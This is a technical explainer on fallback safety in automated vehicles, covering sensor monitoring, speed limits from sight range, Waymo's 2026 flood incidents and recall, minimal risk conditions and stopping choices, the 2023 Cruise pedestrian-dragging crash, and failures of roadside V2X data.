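Cross-checks compare sensors that measure the same thing. If the lidar places a van at 80 metres and the cameras place it at 42, at least one of them is wrong, and a radar reading of 41 would suggest that the error is in the lidar. A car can also compare its sensors with its map. If the lidar gets no return from a building that should be 60 metres away, the lidar's range has probably shrunk, and the farthest landmarks it still detects give a rough estimate of its current range. Cross-checks fail when one cause affects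 both sensors. In dense fog, the cameras and lidar may both miss a pedestrian, so comparing them would reveal no discrepancy.

Perception networks also attach a confidence to each object they report. These confidences are well calibrated if, for example, 80% of the objects with a confidence of 0.8 are actually present. Calibration measured in sunshine may not hold in sleet. Some developers run several networks and treat disagreement among them as a warning. But if every network misses a pedestrian, there is no low confidence to signal the error, because the networks only assign confidences to objects they detect.

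Other software looks for unfamiliar inputs, a task researchers call out-of-distribution detection. It compares the network's internal response to a scene with its responses to the training data, and raises an alarm if they differ too much. This might flag an overturned trailer, but it might equally flag a bus with an odd advertisement. Zheng and colleagues found that planners usually handle physical hazards with formal guarantees, whereas the handling of unfamiliar inputs still relies heavily on empirical testing.

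Finally, the operator can monitor the limits of the ODD directly, using rain sensors, wheel slip, forecasts and official alerts. In December 2025 the robotaxi company Waymo paused its San Francisco service because of a flash flood warning, according to KTVU's *Waymo pauses San Francisco service amid severe weather*. Such a warning covers a whole area for hours, so a car cannot use it to determine whether there is water on the next 60 metres of road.

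### Speed and sight range

Once a car has an estimate of its sight range d, the stopping formula from the brake example also gives its highest safe speed. Solved for v, with reaction time τ and braking a, the formula becomes

v = −aτ + √(a²τ² + 2ad).

A car with a reaction time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 4 m/s² can stop within a sight range of 60 metres if it drives no faster than √(4 + 480) − 2 = 20 m/s, or 72 km/h. If fog cuts the range to 24 metres, the maximum speed drops to √(4 + 192) − 2 = 12 m/s, or 43 km/h. The range shrinks by 60% but the maximum speed falls by only 40%, because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

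The formula assumes the car can brake as hard as planned. Wet roads lengthen the stopping distance, and on packed snow, where deceleration might reach only 2 m/s², the limit at 24 metres falls to just under 9 m/s. Fog that shortens the range often comes with a slippery road, so a developer who adjusts d but not a will set the speed too high.

It also assumes that the obstacle is standing still. If an oncoming car on a narrow lane drives at the same speed and brakes equally hard, each car must stop within half the sight range. For a sight range of 24 metres, that lowers the limit to 8 m/s.

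The right value of d also varies between objects. A lidar that detects a van at 60 metres may not detect a dark tyre on the road until the vehicle is much closer. Even on a clear day, a child can step out from behind a parked car 10 metres ahead.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A false alarm is a monitor's report of a loss that has not happened, and a missed alarm is a real loss that the monitor does not report. Developers can usually reduce one only by accepting more of the other, for example by changing how much blur a camera image may have before the alarm goes off.

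Suppose fog has cut the sight range to 24 metres, but the monitor misses this and the car continues at 20 m/s. If a stationary obstacle appears 24 metres ahead, the car covers 10 metres before it starts to brake. It has 14 metres left and hits the obstacle at about 17 m/s, or 61 km/h. If the monitor instead reports fog on a clear day, the car slows to 12 m/s unnecessarily and loses about 33 seconds per kilometre. A false alarm is more serious if the car responds with a sudden stop, since it may block the lane or get hit from behind.

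False alarms can still be the bigger daily problem, because real losses are rare. A hypothetical fleet of 1,000 cars, each driving ten hours a day, drives 10,000 hours daily. If dangerous sensor loss happens once in 10,000 hours, and the monitor detects 99% of losses but also raises a false alarm every 1,000 hours, the fleet has about ten false alarms and one real alarm a day, and the monitor misses a real loss about once every hundred days. If every alarm stopped a car, ten cars a day would stop unnecessarily, and the staff who dealt with them might come to assume that the next alarm was false too.

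These consequences depend on how the car responds, so a developer can set a different threshold for each response. A weak sign of fog can be enough to make the car slow down, while a stop requires stronger evidence. This method works less well when slowing down is itself the wrong response.

### Flooded roads

On a flooded road, smooth water reflects lidar pulses away from the car, and the camera may show a reflection of the sky. Even a car that detects the water has no direct way to tell how deep it is. Glen Chou, a researcher at Georgia Tech, explains in WSB-TV's *Waymo pauses service in another state after Atlanta flooding issue* (2026) that driverless cars, like human drivers, struggle to estimate the depth of a puddle precisely. The right response depends on the depth. A car can drive slowly through a few centimetres of water, but about 30 centimetres of fast-moving water can carry away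 a small car.

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. It detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on, according to the company's recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). The Washington Times (2026), citing a local newspaper, placed the incident in San Antonio, though the filing does not name the city. The flood swept the car into Salado Creek (AccuWeather, *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents*, 2026). Nobody was hurt.

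The car's sensors had therefore detected the flood. Waymo said the defect was that a vehicle "may slow but not stop" when it detects such water on a faster road. A limit based on sight range would not have prevented this, because it ensures that the car can stop but not that it will. Zheng and colleagues describe planners that might handle the situation better by keeping a safe response available for each of several possible outcomes while it is still unclear which one is true. A car with such a planner would approach the water slowly enough to stop at its edge, and would enter only after establishing that it was shallow. Otherwise, it would have to stop or turn round.

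Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles and estimated that all of them had the defect. By the day of the incident, it had already used weather limits and map changes to restrict where and when its cars could drive. These restrictions narrowed the operational design domain (ODD) but did not make the cars any better at judging water. In *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), NHTSA noted on 11 May that the final remedy was still under development.

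The interim restrictions work only if a person or system predicts the flood in time. On 20 May a weather station in Atlanta measured 4.27 inches (108 mm) of rain in two hours during a sudden storm (AccuWeather, *Multiple Waymos drive into Atlanta floodwaters, marking second incident in a month*, 2026). A spokesperson told FOX 5 Atlanta that an empty Waymo car got stuck before the National Weather Service had issued any flood alert and before the company's other triggers had taken effect (*Waymo suspends Atlanta service after sudden downpour traps driverless car*). Here the ODD monitoring did miss an alarm. Another Waymo car repeatedly drove into flooded streets with a journalist on board. She told WSB-TV that it had not slowed as much as she expected before it hit the water. Waymo suspended service in six cities that month.

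Waymo had watched the forecast for hours and reduced the number of cars on the road before a storm flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November, according to Infobae's *Una tormenta histórica inundó San Francisco y dejó robotaxis de Waymo varados* (2026). The city's mayor still counted at least five stalled Waymo cars. CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one blocking traffic at a flooded junction near the Panhandle park and another disabled on Bayshore Boulevard. A third stopped in deep water with a passenger inside, and Waymo's staff took half an hour to move it remotely to the right-hand lane. The company paused its Bay Area service at about 11 a.m., after these cars had stalled.

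Human drivers got into trouble in the same storm. Firefighters in San Jose rescued a woman from a car in floodwater and brought a man to safety by boat, according to CBS News' *Heavy rain causes flooding in San Francisco Bay Area*. The counts of stalled cars and the rescue reports can't show whether the robotaxis did worse, because they don't include how many cars of each kind met deep water or how many of those turned back.

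Waymo acted earlier before the next storm. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that the company paused its Bay Area service at 4 a.m. on 23 November and did not announce when it would resume. A pause like this keeps cars out of floods they cannot assess, but riders lose service everywhere, including on streets that stay dry.

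## Stopping as a fallback, and when stopping is itself dangerous

A planned stop, unlike a stall in floodwater, consists of a minimal risk manoeuvre (MRM) and the minimal risk condition (MRC) it ends in. Despite these names, the stop is not always the least risky option. Whether it is depends on where the vehicle stops, how long it stays there and what else it could have done.

### From "minimal" to "mitigated"

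In January 2020, the British standards body BSI defined a minimal risk condition as a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". By June it had changed this to a stable, stopped condition that serves "to reduce the risk of a crash", as BSI's *Minimal risk condition* (2020) records. A vehicle can meet the newer definition even if it passed a better place to stop. J3016 also refers only to the risk of a crash. FAME's *Minimal risk condition* (2023) adds "or other loss" in its explanation, which could cover harm to a patient whose ambulance cannot get past the stopped vehicle.

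The UN rules of June 2026 use the term "mitigated risk condition". During the final drafting, the working group replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in an annex table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition", according to GlobalAutoRegs. The new wording implies that a stop may only lower the risk, and that a safer option may have existed.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises a proposed explanation for manufacturers, under which the rules determine when a vehicle must reach an MRC but not how it gets there or where it stops. The vehicle should be fully stopped with its parking brake on, and its hazard lights may be on. Acceptable examples range from stopping in the lane to driving to the nearest parking spot.

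SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), an April proposal, says that every ADS that leaves its ODD must aim for a safe location, whether or not a person is available to take over. But SAE's *ADS* (2026), another April proposal, on reporting, says that the regulation does not define an unsafe stopping place or require manufacturers to report when a vehicle reaches an MRC in one. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the working group removed provisions on the chosen location from its draft guidance in July and postponed the question of stops that contribute to a later collision. In September the UK submitted a paper on open questions, including the definition of the MRC. For now, a car that stops just beyond a blind bend may well comply with the rules.

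### Four ways to stop

ISO 23793-1 (ISO, 2024) divides minimal risk manoeuvres (MRMs) into stops in a traffic lane and stops on the road shoulder. The simplest lane stop is a straight stop, in which the vehicle brakes without following the lane. In an in-lane stop, it also steers to stay between the lane markings. The UN guidance adds the option of leaving the road and parking. The vehicle needs progressively more working equipment to make a straight stop, an in-lane stop, a shoulder stop, and a stop off the road.

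| Manoeuvre | Steering | Speed control | Sensing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Holds the wheels straight | Brakes only | Almost none |
| In-lane stop | Follows the lane | Brakes only | Lane position and objects ahead |
| Shoulder stop | Follows the lane, then crosses to the shoulder | Brakes, and sometimes power to reach a gap | Also traffic beside and behind, and free space on the shoulder |
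| Drive to a safe place | Normal driving | Brakes and power | Nearly everything, including the map and the vehicle's location |

A car that stops in a straight line on a bend can leave its lane. At 20 m/s (72 km/h), a car braking at 4 m/s² needs 50 metres to stop. On a curve with a radius of 500 metres, a straight path of that length departs from the curve by 2.5 metres. In a lane 3.5 metres wide, a car of normal width would end up well over the line.

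Under UN Regulation No. 157, which covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, the system should aim to brake no harder than 4 m/s² during an MRM, except very briefly or after a severe failure. If the driver ignores a request to take over, the system must wait at least ten seconds after the request before starting the manoeuvre, unless a severe failure occurs, in which case it may start immediately. A vehicle braking at 4 m/s² stops no faster than the earlier car with half its brakes, which needed about nine seconds from 130 km/h. The braking limit gives drivers behind some time to react, but it also means a damaged system has to steer for longer.

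ISO's standard also covers switching from one type of stop to another. For example, a vehicle heading for the shoulder may find a broken-down lorry there and have to stop in its lane instead. The standard gives only general principles for choosing the type of stop, and it doesn't cover how a vehicle detects that it needs an MRM.

### Keeping a stop ready

Safe Halt, described earlier, depends on an emergency path that the main software prepares before anything goes wrong. One common scheme for keeping such a path ready repeats four steps, perhaps ten times a second:

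1. The planner works out the next short stretch of normal driving.
2. It adds a stopping trajectory that begins where this stretch ends.
3. It checks that trajectory against the edges of the road and against every position that other road users could reach in the meantime.
4. If the trajectory passes, the vehicle drives the stretch and stores the new stop. If it fails, the vehicle carries out the stop it stored in the previous round.

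The reasoning resembles mathematical induction. If a vehicle starts with a valid way to stop, and continues only after finding another, it always has one available.

This guarantee depends on the assumptions behind the check. If the planner assumed that the lorry ahead could brake at no more than 6 m/s² and the lorry then hits a barrier, the stored stop may be too long. The stored stop also becomes outdated while the vehicle carries it out. Braking from 20 m/s at 4 m/s² takes five seconds, long enough for a pedestrian to step into the road. Safe Halt has its own obstacle detection for this reason.

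The planner can also exclude trajectories that end where the vehicle must not stop. If no stored trajectory may end on a level crossing, the vehicle can enter only when it has a path out on the far side. At 50 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², it must decide at least 24 metres before the tracks.

### Does stopping minimize risk?

The case for stopping as a general rule goes like this:

1. A vehicle that cannot drive normally is more likely to cause a crash while it moves.
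2. A stationary vehicle cannot drive into anybody.
3. The vehicle is therefore safest when it stands still.
4. A vehicle should do whatever carries the least risk.
5. A vehicle that cannot drive normally should therefore stop.

The opening claim is generally true, but the increase in danger may be small, as when a car loses only a side radar. Standing still is not necessarily the safest option either, because although a stationary vehicle cannot drive into anybody, other people can drive into it or need the space it occupies. The argument also leaves out the danger of the stopping manoeuvre, which may involve crossing two lanes with poor rear vision. And to find the least risky option, the vehicle has to compare its choices using sensors whose faults may be the reason for stopping.

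Like Stolte and colleagues, Kröger and Brettin (2026) warn in *Automated vehicles* that an MRC is not necessarily a safe state. A defensible version of the rule would be that a vehicle should stop if the manoeuvre and the wait until somebody removes the vehicle or it can drive again together carry less risk than every other available option. Applying this rule requires estimating the risk of each option.

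### Four bad places to stop

On a motorway, the main danger to a stopped car is being hit from behind. A driver at 120 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 143 metres to stop. If a bend or a lorry hides the stationary car until the last 100 metres, the driver must swerve to avoid hitting it. A car that can still steer and keep up a moderate speed is usually safer continuing to the shoulder. A car that has lost its drive motor may have no choice but to roll as far to the side as it can.

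A tunnel often has no shoulder, and smoke from a burning vehicle cannot easily escape. Satellite positioning fails inside, and the mobile connection may fail too. Kröger and Brettin list radio dead spots among the reasons for an MRM, so a vehicle whose rules require a connection could stop in a tunnel merely because it lost signal there. At 40 km/h, a car needs 90 seconds to get through a one-kilometre tunnel, while a recovery truck might take half an hour to arrive. A car with a fault should normally leave the tunnel before stopping, unless the fault prevents controlled driving or the car is on fire. Detecting the problem before the entrance is better still, because the car can pull over or turn off there.

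A level crossing is the clearest example of a place where stopping is dangerous. A train travelling at 100 km/h and braking at 0.7 m/s² needs about 550 metres to stop. A five-metre car that has just entered a ten-metre crossing can clear it in 11 seconds at walking pace. If the car can still move and its path is visible, driving off the crossing with almost any fault is less dangerous than staying there.

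A car that stops in front of a fire station at night may have little risk of a collision, but it can delay a fire engine, much like the car that blocked an ambulance in a narrow street. To prevent this, the planner's map would need to mark the exits of fire stations and hospitals as places not to stop. The map would still not mark a street where a fire crew had just begun to unroll its hoses. There the car needs to recognise the crew's instructions and remain able to move out of the way.

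Continuing and standing still carry different dangers in all four places. In the tunnel and on the level crossing, the vehicle can get out of danger by driving a short distance. In front of the fire station, it has to consider people its sensors cannot detect.

### Stopping compared with driving on

The risk of a stop can be written as

R_stop = m + h·T,

where m is the probability of a crash during the manoeuvre, h the crash rate per hour while the vehicle stands there, and T the number of hours it stands there. The risk of limping on, meaning driving slowly to a better place with reduced capability, is

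R_limp = g·t + r,

where g is the crash rate per hour of impaired driving, t the driving time and r the risk at the destination. These are good approximations as long as the probabilities are small.

Suppose a car on a motorway loses some of its rear sensing two kilometres before an exit. The figures in this table are invented and give the expected number of crashes per 100,000 such events.

| Option | While moving | While standing | Total |
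|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane for 30 minutes (h = 0.02) | 10 | 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Stop on the shoulder for one hour (h = 0.001) | 40 | 100 | 140 |
| Drive to the exit at 60 km/h and park (g = 0.03) | 100 | 0 | 100 |

With these numbers, limping to the exit is slightly better than stopping on the shoulder and ten times better than stopping in the lane. If g is above 0.042, however, stopping on the shoulder is better than limping to the exit. If a recovery crew could clear the lane within five minutes instead of thirty, the total for a lane stop would fall from 1,010 to 177. A fuller comparison would also weight each crash by its severity, which would count further against stopping in the motorway lane.

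The best argument for stopping is that developers can estimate its risk in advance more easily than the risk of driving on. Road authorities have records of collisions with stationary vehicles, so h can at least be estimated. The value of g depends on what exactly has failed and whether it will get worse, and a damaged vehicle may assess both poorly. If its estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten, driving to the exit might cause 1,000 crashes instead of 100, and stopping on the shoulder would be more prudent. This is a reason to choose a good stopping place nearby over a better one far away, but not to stop in a live lane when the car can reach a shoulder.

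### A hierarchy of stops

A vehicle that can stop in several ways needs an order of preference among them. In *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance of Automated Driving Systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) treat the MRC as one way to keep a vehicle inside its ODD throughout a trip, which is necessary because the developer's safety argument covers only driving inside the ODD. They call for hierarchies of MRCs because vehicles can lose capability in many different ways, and one type of MRC cannot deal with them all.

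In Kröger and Brettin's summary, the hierarchy depends on how restrictive each MRC is, and whether one is acceptable depends on how often vehicles resort to it, how risky the position is, and how quickly somebody resolves the situation. Frequency is easy to overlook. Suppose, with the invented figures above, that a fleet uses the shoulder stop once in 1,000 driving hours and the lane stop once in a million. Shoulder stops then cause 1.4 crashes per million driving hours, and lane stops only about 0.01. A developer could accept the lane stop as a rare last resort, but if the fleet used it as often as the shoulder stop, it would cause about ten crashes per million hours.

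The same calculation shows why a developer cannot assess the stop separately from the rest of the service. A more sensitive fault monitor triggers more stops, and a smaller recovery crew makes each one last longer. Either change can make an acceptable stopping place unacceptable, even though the stopping software is the same.

### What a vehicle should have managed

A hierarchy ranks the stops, but it does not determine which one a developer has promised. Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, argues in an essay for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society that J3016 uses "minimal risk condition" in two senses. He proposes to separate them:

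- The attainable MRC is the state the vehicle can reach given the limits of its ADS, of the rest of the vehicle and of its surroundings.
- The expected MRC is the state it should reach given the limits of the rest of the vehicle and of its surroundings, but assuming an ADS that works.

If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be unable to reach the shoulder whatever its software does. Stopping in the lane is then both the attainable and the expected MRC. The same is true if a blizzard blocks a narrow road for everyone. But if hitting a deer destroys important sensors and the car can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, the attainable MRC may be a stop in the lane. The expected MRC is still the shoulder, because the car can roll and steer and the road is open. The ADS has therefore failed, even if nobody could reasonably blame its developer.

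Smith draws the distinction mainly because the definition of Level 4 is circular without it. If an MRC is whatever state the system can reach, any system that can stop meets the Level 4 requirement to reach an MRC without human help. A Level 3 system that halts in its lane when the driver fails to respond would then count as Level 4. Under his proposal, a Level 4 developer promises that the vehicle will stop outside the active lanes unless its mechanical parts or the road prevent it, and a less capable ADS is held to the same standard.

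His proposal requires a boundary between the ADS and the rest of the vehicle, which he admits is difficult to draw. A brake actuator might belong to either, particularly in a vehicle designed from the start to have no driver. The proposal's minimum for ordinary roads may also not suit tunnels and bridges without a shoulder, where the surroundings always excuse a lane stop. Still, it answers a question that the UN's wording leaves open, because a regulator could ask both whether a stop reduced the risk and whether a working system would have stopped somewhere better.

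### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

Pulling out of traffic is usually preferred to stopping in the lane. A crash in San Francisco showed how this preference can cause harm when the software misjudges what has just happened. Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, commissioned the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering consultancy Exponent to analyse the crash, and published their reports in January 2024.

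On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a woman who was crossing near Fifth and Market Streets. The impact threw her into the path of a Cruise car in the next lane, which had nobody on board. The car's software had been tracking her, but after the first impact it tracked her only intermittently. The car had barely started to brake when it struck her at about 30 km/h. It ran over her and stopped.

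According to Exponent, the collision detection software then wrongly classified the event as a side impact, and the car was programmed to respond to side impacts by pulling over out of traffic. If the software had classified it as a frontal collision with a pedestrian, the car would have stayed where it was. Instead it moved off with the woman underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 mph (12 km/h). A wide-angle camera on the left side had her feet and lower legs in view from the impact until the final stop. The software briefly detected her legs but did not classify them as part of a person or track them. The car stopped again because a monitor registered abnormal wheel motion. The woman survived with serious injuries.

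Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some kind of impact and would not have driven on without investigating. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month, and in November the company recalled 950 vehicles to change how their software responds after a collision.

Pulling over would have been a reasonable response to a light side impact. The failure began when the software lost track of the pedestrian, whose position it needed to know accurately both to avoid her and to decide what to do afterwards. A fallback that relies on the same perception as normal driving can therefore fail for the same reason, even if the steering and brakes work perfectly.

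The crash also suggests that, after an impact, a car should compare the risk of moving with the risk of staying put. Suppose, with invented figures, that standing in a city lane for five minutes carries a 1 in 2,000 chance of a serious injury. If moving would certainly injure a person under the car just as badly, the car should move only if the chance that somebody is there is below 1 in 2,000. Identifying the most probable type of collision is not enough, because a classifier can assign a 99% probability to a side impact and still leave a 1 in 100 chance that somebody is underneath. After any unexplained impact, a car should therefore normally stay put until a person has checked. The main exceptions are places where waiting is extremely dangerous, such as a level crossing with a train approaching.

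### Leaving the stop

The Cruise car moved off by itself after its first halt, before anyone had confirmed that it was safe to do so. Rules on leaving an MRC might not have prevented this, since the car had not yet finished its manoeuvre. Once a vehicle has finished, Kröger and Brettin describe four sets of requirements for moving it again:

- European Union rules allow a fully automated vehicle to leave an MRC only after the cause has gone. Self-checks by the ADS, an operator on board or remotely, or both, must confirm this.
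- ISO 23793-1 always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes driving.
- In Germany, a remote operator checks the manoeuvres that the ADS proposes and accepts one. If the vehicle asks for an alternative, the operator must suggest one.
- In Switzerland, the operator also reviews the proposals, but if the ADS cannot leave by itself, only a driver at the scene may move the vehicle.

The EU's wording appears to permit a restart based on self-checks alone, while the ISO standard does not, so a manufacturer following both has to involve a person. None of these requirements gives a detailed procedure, and Kröger and Brettin found no guidance on what to do when the cause persists and somebody has to remove the vehicle. They also found nothing specific on partial failures, such as a car that has lost its backup power supply but otherwise works.

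The right next step depends on why the vehicle stopped. Kröger and Brettin collected almost 30 reasons and sorted them into failures inside the ODD, trips that reach the edge of the ODD, and events that the designers had not considered. Rain may end within minutes, after which the car can continue. A broken steering motor will not recover, so the operator can only decide whether the car should stay where it is or move a short way.

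When a car has stopped in a motorway lane, Kröger and Brettin want the operator to check quickly whether it can reach the shoulder. Moving it is also risky, because the connection may drop halfway, the faulty car may swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who have adjusted to a stationary obstacle may be surprised when it moves. Staying on the shoulder can be the right choice even for a car that has fully recovered, because it needs a long gap to rejoin traffic. Accelerating to 100 km/h at 2.5 m/s² takes about 11 seconds and 154 metres. On a city street, the difference in speed is smaller and the operator has more time to decide.

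The operator gets most of the information for this decision from the stranded vehicle. If a faulty camera caused the stop, the operator may be looking through that camera. An ADS that checks itself has the same problem. Independent information, such as a call to the passengers or a view from someone at the roadside, is most valuable when the vehicle's own equipment may be faulty.

Kröger and Brettin held two brainstorming sessions with up to eight experts and drew scenario trees for five reasons to stop. Each tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether backup power is available, that lead to different end states. In most cases the vehicle could start its MRM safely and reach an MRC. In some, it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design conditions. Many sequences ended with a temporary return to the road, sometimes with a partly defective ADS. The trees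 have no probabilities, so they show which decisions an operator might face but not how often. Kröger and Brettin present their comparison of risks as illustrative. Their study covers only private cars, and the shoulder may not have enough room if several vehicles from a robotaxi fleet stop there at once.

Sometimes staying and moving are both unacceptable. Kröger and Brettin suggest that developers avoid such cases by narrowing the ODD, so that a vehicle does not drive where its fallback would leave it in an unacceptable position, even if it can drive there normally. Applied literally, this rule would close many tunnels and bridges to driverless cars. A developer could instead let a car enter only if it has enough working backup equipment to get through after any single fault, and otherwise have it take another route.

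## Depending on signals and roadside data

A connected road can prevent some of these bad stops, for example by reporting a blocked tunnel before the vehicle enters it. But the vehicle then relies on equipment that its developer did not build and cannot inspect.

### What a vehicle uses road data for

Signal timing data lets a car coast towards a red light instead of braking late. The car can also receive warnings of ice, roadworks or a stationary vehicle beyond the range of its sensors. Roadside cameras and lidars can report objects hidden from the car, such as a cyclist behind a lorry. Traffic centres can also send permitted routes and lanes. In an example from AustriaTech, an Austrian transport agency, vehicles receive an instruction to use lane 2 because a construction site blocks lane 1 500 metres ahead.

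A vehicle's use of a message is advisory if a lost or false message makes the trip slower or less comfortable but no more dangerous. If a lost or false message might lead the vehicle to do something dangerous, safety depends on the message. For example, a car's use of a traffic light's timing message is advisory if the car reads the light with its camera and uses the message to save energy. But if the car enters the junction only because the message indicates green, its safety depends on the message.

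A car can come to depend on roadside data that was meant to be advisory, without anyone intending it. Suppose parked vans limit a car's view at a junction to 24 metres, which allows an approach speed of 12 m/s with the reaction time and braking assumed earlier. A roadside camera extends the view to 60 metres, so the developer lets the car approach at 20 m/s. If the camera fails, the car needs 32 metres to brake to 12 m/s, plus 10 metres for every half-second it takes to detect the failure.

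### Five ways road data fails

| Failure | Example | How the vehicle detects it | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | A roadside unit loses power | A regular message does not arrive in time | Read the signal by camera, or approach ready to stop |
| Late | The network delays a message by two seconds | The time stamp is too old | Predict movement over a short delay, otherwise discard the message |
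| Out of date | A lane map predates the roadworks, or a frozen controller repeats an old phase | The version has expired, or a countdown does not count down | Ignore that item and use cameras and the on-board map |
| Wrong | A roadside lidar has shifted on its pole | Reported objects do not line up with the vehicle's own detections | Correct the error if the vehicle can measure it, otherwise ignore the source |
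| Contradicted | The message indicates green and the camera sees red | The vehicle compares the two directly | Take the more cautious reading and slow down or stop |

*LAST-V2X* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a framework for testing connected-vehicle software in simulation, classifies such failures by what the receiver can notice. Lost or delayed data is "stale-but-detectable" because the receiver can see that its latest data is getting older. Data from a frozen controller is "fresh-but-wrong" because it arrives on time and looks current. A failure is "silent-by-absence" if nobody ever sends the information, as when a crossing car has no radio.

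Timeouts deal with missing signal data. If messages come every T seconds with a usual delay L, the newest data is at least kT + L old after k losses in a row. With T = 0.1 and L = 0.05 seconds, five losses in a row exceed a limit of half a second. *Human Driver Temperament and the Safety Impact of a C-V2X Denial-of-Service* (2026) uses that limit in a traffic simulation, after which the car takes one second to switch to one of two fallbacks. It either brakes at 3 m/s² and waits before the stop line until fresh data arrives, or drives on using its own sensors. The simulated sensors cannot detect the traffic light, so a car that drives on may run a red. At 15 m/s, the timeout, handover and braking take 60 metres. A car closer to the line than that when the data stops needs another source of signal data, such as a camera that can detect the light's colour.

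Timeouts work less well for hazard warnings, because a vehicle that receives no warning cannot tell whether the road is clear or unmonitored. It can treat the lack of a warning as an all-clear only if the roadside unit sends regular confirmation that it is monitoring that location.

Wrong data that looks fresh is the most dangerous of the five because timeouts don't catch it. Road operators can catch some of it at the source, for example with a monitor that compares the broadcast phase with the current flowing through the lamps. When the vehicle cannot check a message itself, its developer can let the message make the car more cautious but never less. For example, the car would stop for a reported red light but would need more than a reported green light to go.

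However, the cautious response isn't always obvious. Suppose a roadside unit reports a pedestrian in the lane 40 metres ahead and the car's sensors detect nobody. If a van blocks the car's view of that spot, the report and the sensor data are consistent, and the car should slow down. If the lidar has a clear view of empty road there, the report is probably false, and hard braking could cause a collision from behind. The car should then slow gently while it takes a few more measurements. To tell the two cases apart, the car needs a record of which areas its sensors can currently see, as well as a list of the objects they detect.

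Vehicles can also reduce their reliance on a weakening link in stages. *Cooperative Safety Intelligence over V2X Networks* (2025), a survey, describes a sequence in which vehicles first exchange compressed data, then only lists of objects or occupied space, and finally rely on their own sensors with larger safety margins. They resume the exchange only after a delay or a stricter test.

### Signatures and plausibility checks

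People may also send false messages deliberately, and digital signatures protect against some of these. The sender computes a signature from the message and a secret key, and the receiver checks it with a matching public key that a trusted authority has certified. A valid signature shows that a certified device sent the message and that nobody has changed it since. It does not show that the content is true, because a roadside unit with a misaligned lidar will still put valid signatures on its wrong measurements.

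Plausibility checks test a message's content. A receiver can reject messages that report a car jumping 40 metres in a tenth of a second, two vehicles in the same place, or green lights for conflicting directions. These checks catch gross errors but not small ones, such as a parked car placed one metre too far to the left.

### How old may a message be?

A car moving at 15 m/s travels 30 metres in two seconds. If a message from a roadside sensor is two seconds old, a stationary obstacle that was 50 metres ahead when the sensor measured it is now 20 metres ahead, too close for the car to stop with ordinary braking. A cyclist riding at 5 m/s has moved 10 metres in the same time.

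The maximum permitted age depends on the decision. Suppose a child steps out from behind a bus when the car is D metres away, and a roadside camera detects her immediately. The car covers v·A metres before the message reaches it at age A, then reacts for τ seconds and brakes at a. It stops in time if

A ≤ D/v − τ − v/(2a).

With D = 50 metres, τ = 0.5 seconds and a = 4 m/s², the limit is 3.25 seconds at 10 m/s and 0.96 seconds at 15 m/s. At 20 m/s it is negative, so even an instant message would come too late, and the car has to approach more slowly. Nikou et al. (2026), in *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action*, apply similar reasoning to messages sent from the vehicle to the roadside. When an ambulance requests right of way at a signal, its distance and speed determine how long the roadside equipment has to decide.

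Locating a moving object accurately requires fresher data. If the car can tolerate an error of one metre, a report on the cyclist may be only 0.2 seconds old. If the car assumes that she continues at the same speed, and she can brake or accelerate at no more than 2 m/s², the report may be up to one second old. Prediction therefore lets the car use older data, as long as people behave roughly as expected.

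Signal timing messages describe future light changes. A message that the light will turn red at 14:03:27 is still correct two seconds later if the signal follows a fixed plan. But many signals adapt to traffic or clear the way for ambulances. For these signals, the permitted age of a message must be shorter than the shortest notice at which the controller can change the lights. A lane map can still be usable after months if nobody has altered the road.

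All these limits require the sender's and receiver's clocks to agree. If the sender's clock is one second ahead, a message that is two seconds old appears to be one second old.

### Shared perception over a bad link

In shared perception, a vehicle combines its own detections with those of roadside sensors or other vehicles. Sun, Huang and Cao (2026), in *CoMET*, tested this on V2X-Seq, a public dataset recorded by a vehicle and roadside lidars. The vehicle could use only messages captured at least 0, 100, 200 or 400 milliseconds before each decision, and had to place the reported objects using position data available at that moment. The score is again average precision, but here a detection is correct only if its box overlaps the true one by at least 70%.

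Misplaced roadside detections did much more harm than late ones. Across the four delays, the vehicle averaged about 62 alone and 63.2 with the detections, so they barely helped. When the team positioned the same detections using corrections that the dataset's makers had calculated afterwards, the average rose to 69.5. With those corrections, adding a 400-millisecond delay lowered the score by only 2.3 points.

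The error was mostly a slowly drifting shift, the same for every object in a message. CoMET, the team's remedy, measures this shift on objects that both the vehicle and the roadside unit detect. It then corrects the positions of all the reported objects by that amount, including those the vehicle cannot see. Since 38% of messages contained no shared object, a filter carries the last estimate forward and treats it as less certain over time. CoMET raised the score to 66.6, achieving slightly more than half of the possible gain.

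Two features of the test probably exaggerate the effect of position errors. First, the overlap rule is so strict that a car 1.8 metres wide fails it if its reported position is 0.4 metres off to one side, though another vehicle could still avoid it easily. Second, Sun and colleagues found that the dataset's makers had used their corrections to place the "true" positions of objects visible only from the roadside. The 69.5 therefore partly reflects agreement with positions derived from the same corrections. For 28% of the validation messages, the correction was a placeholder value of zero.

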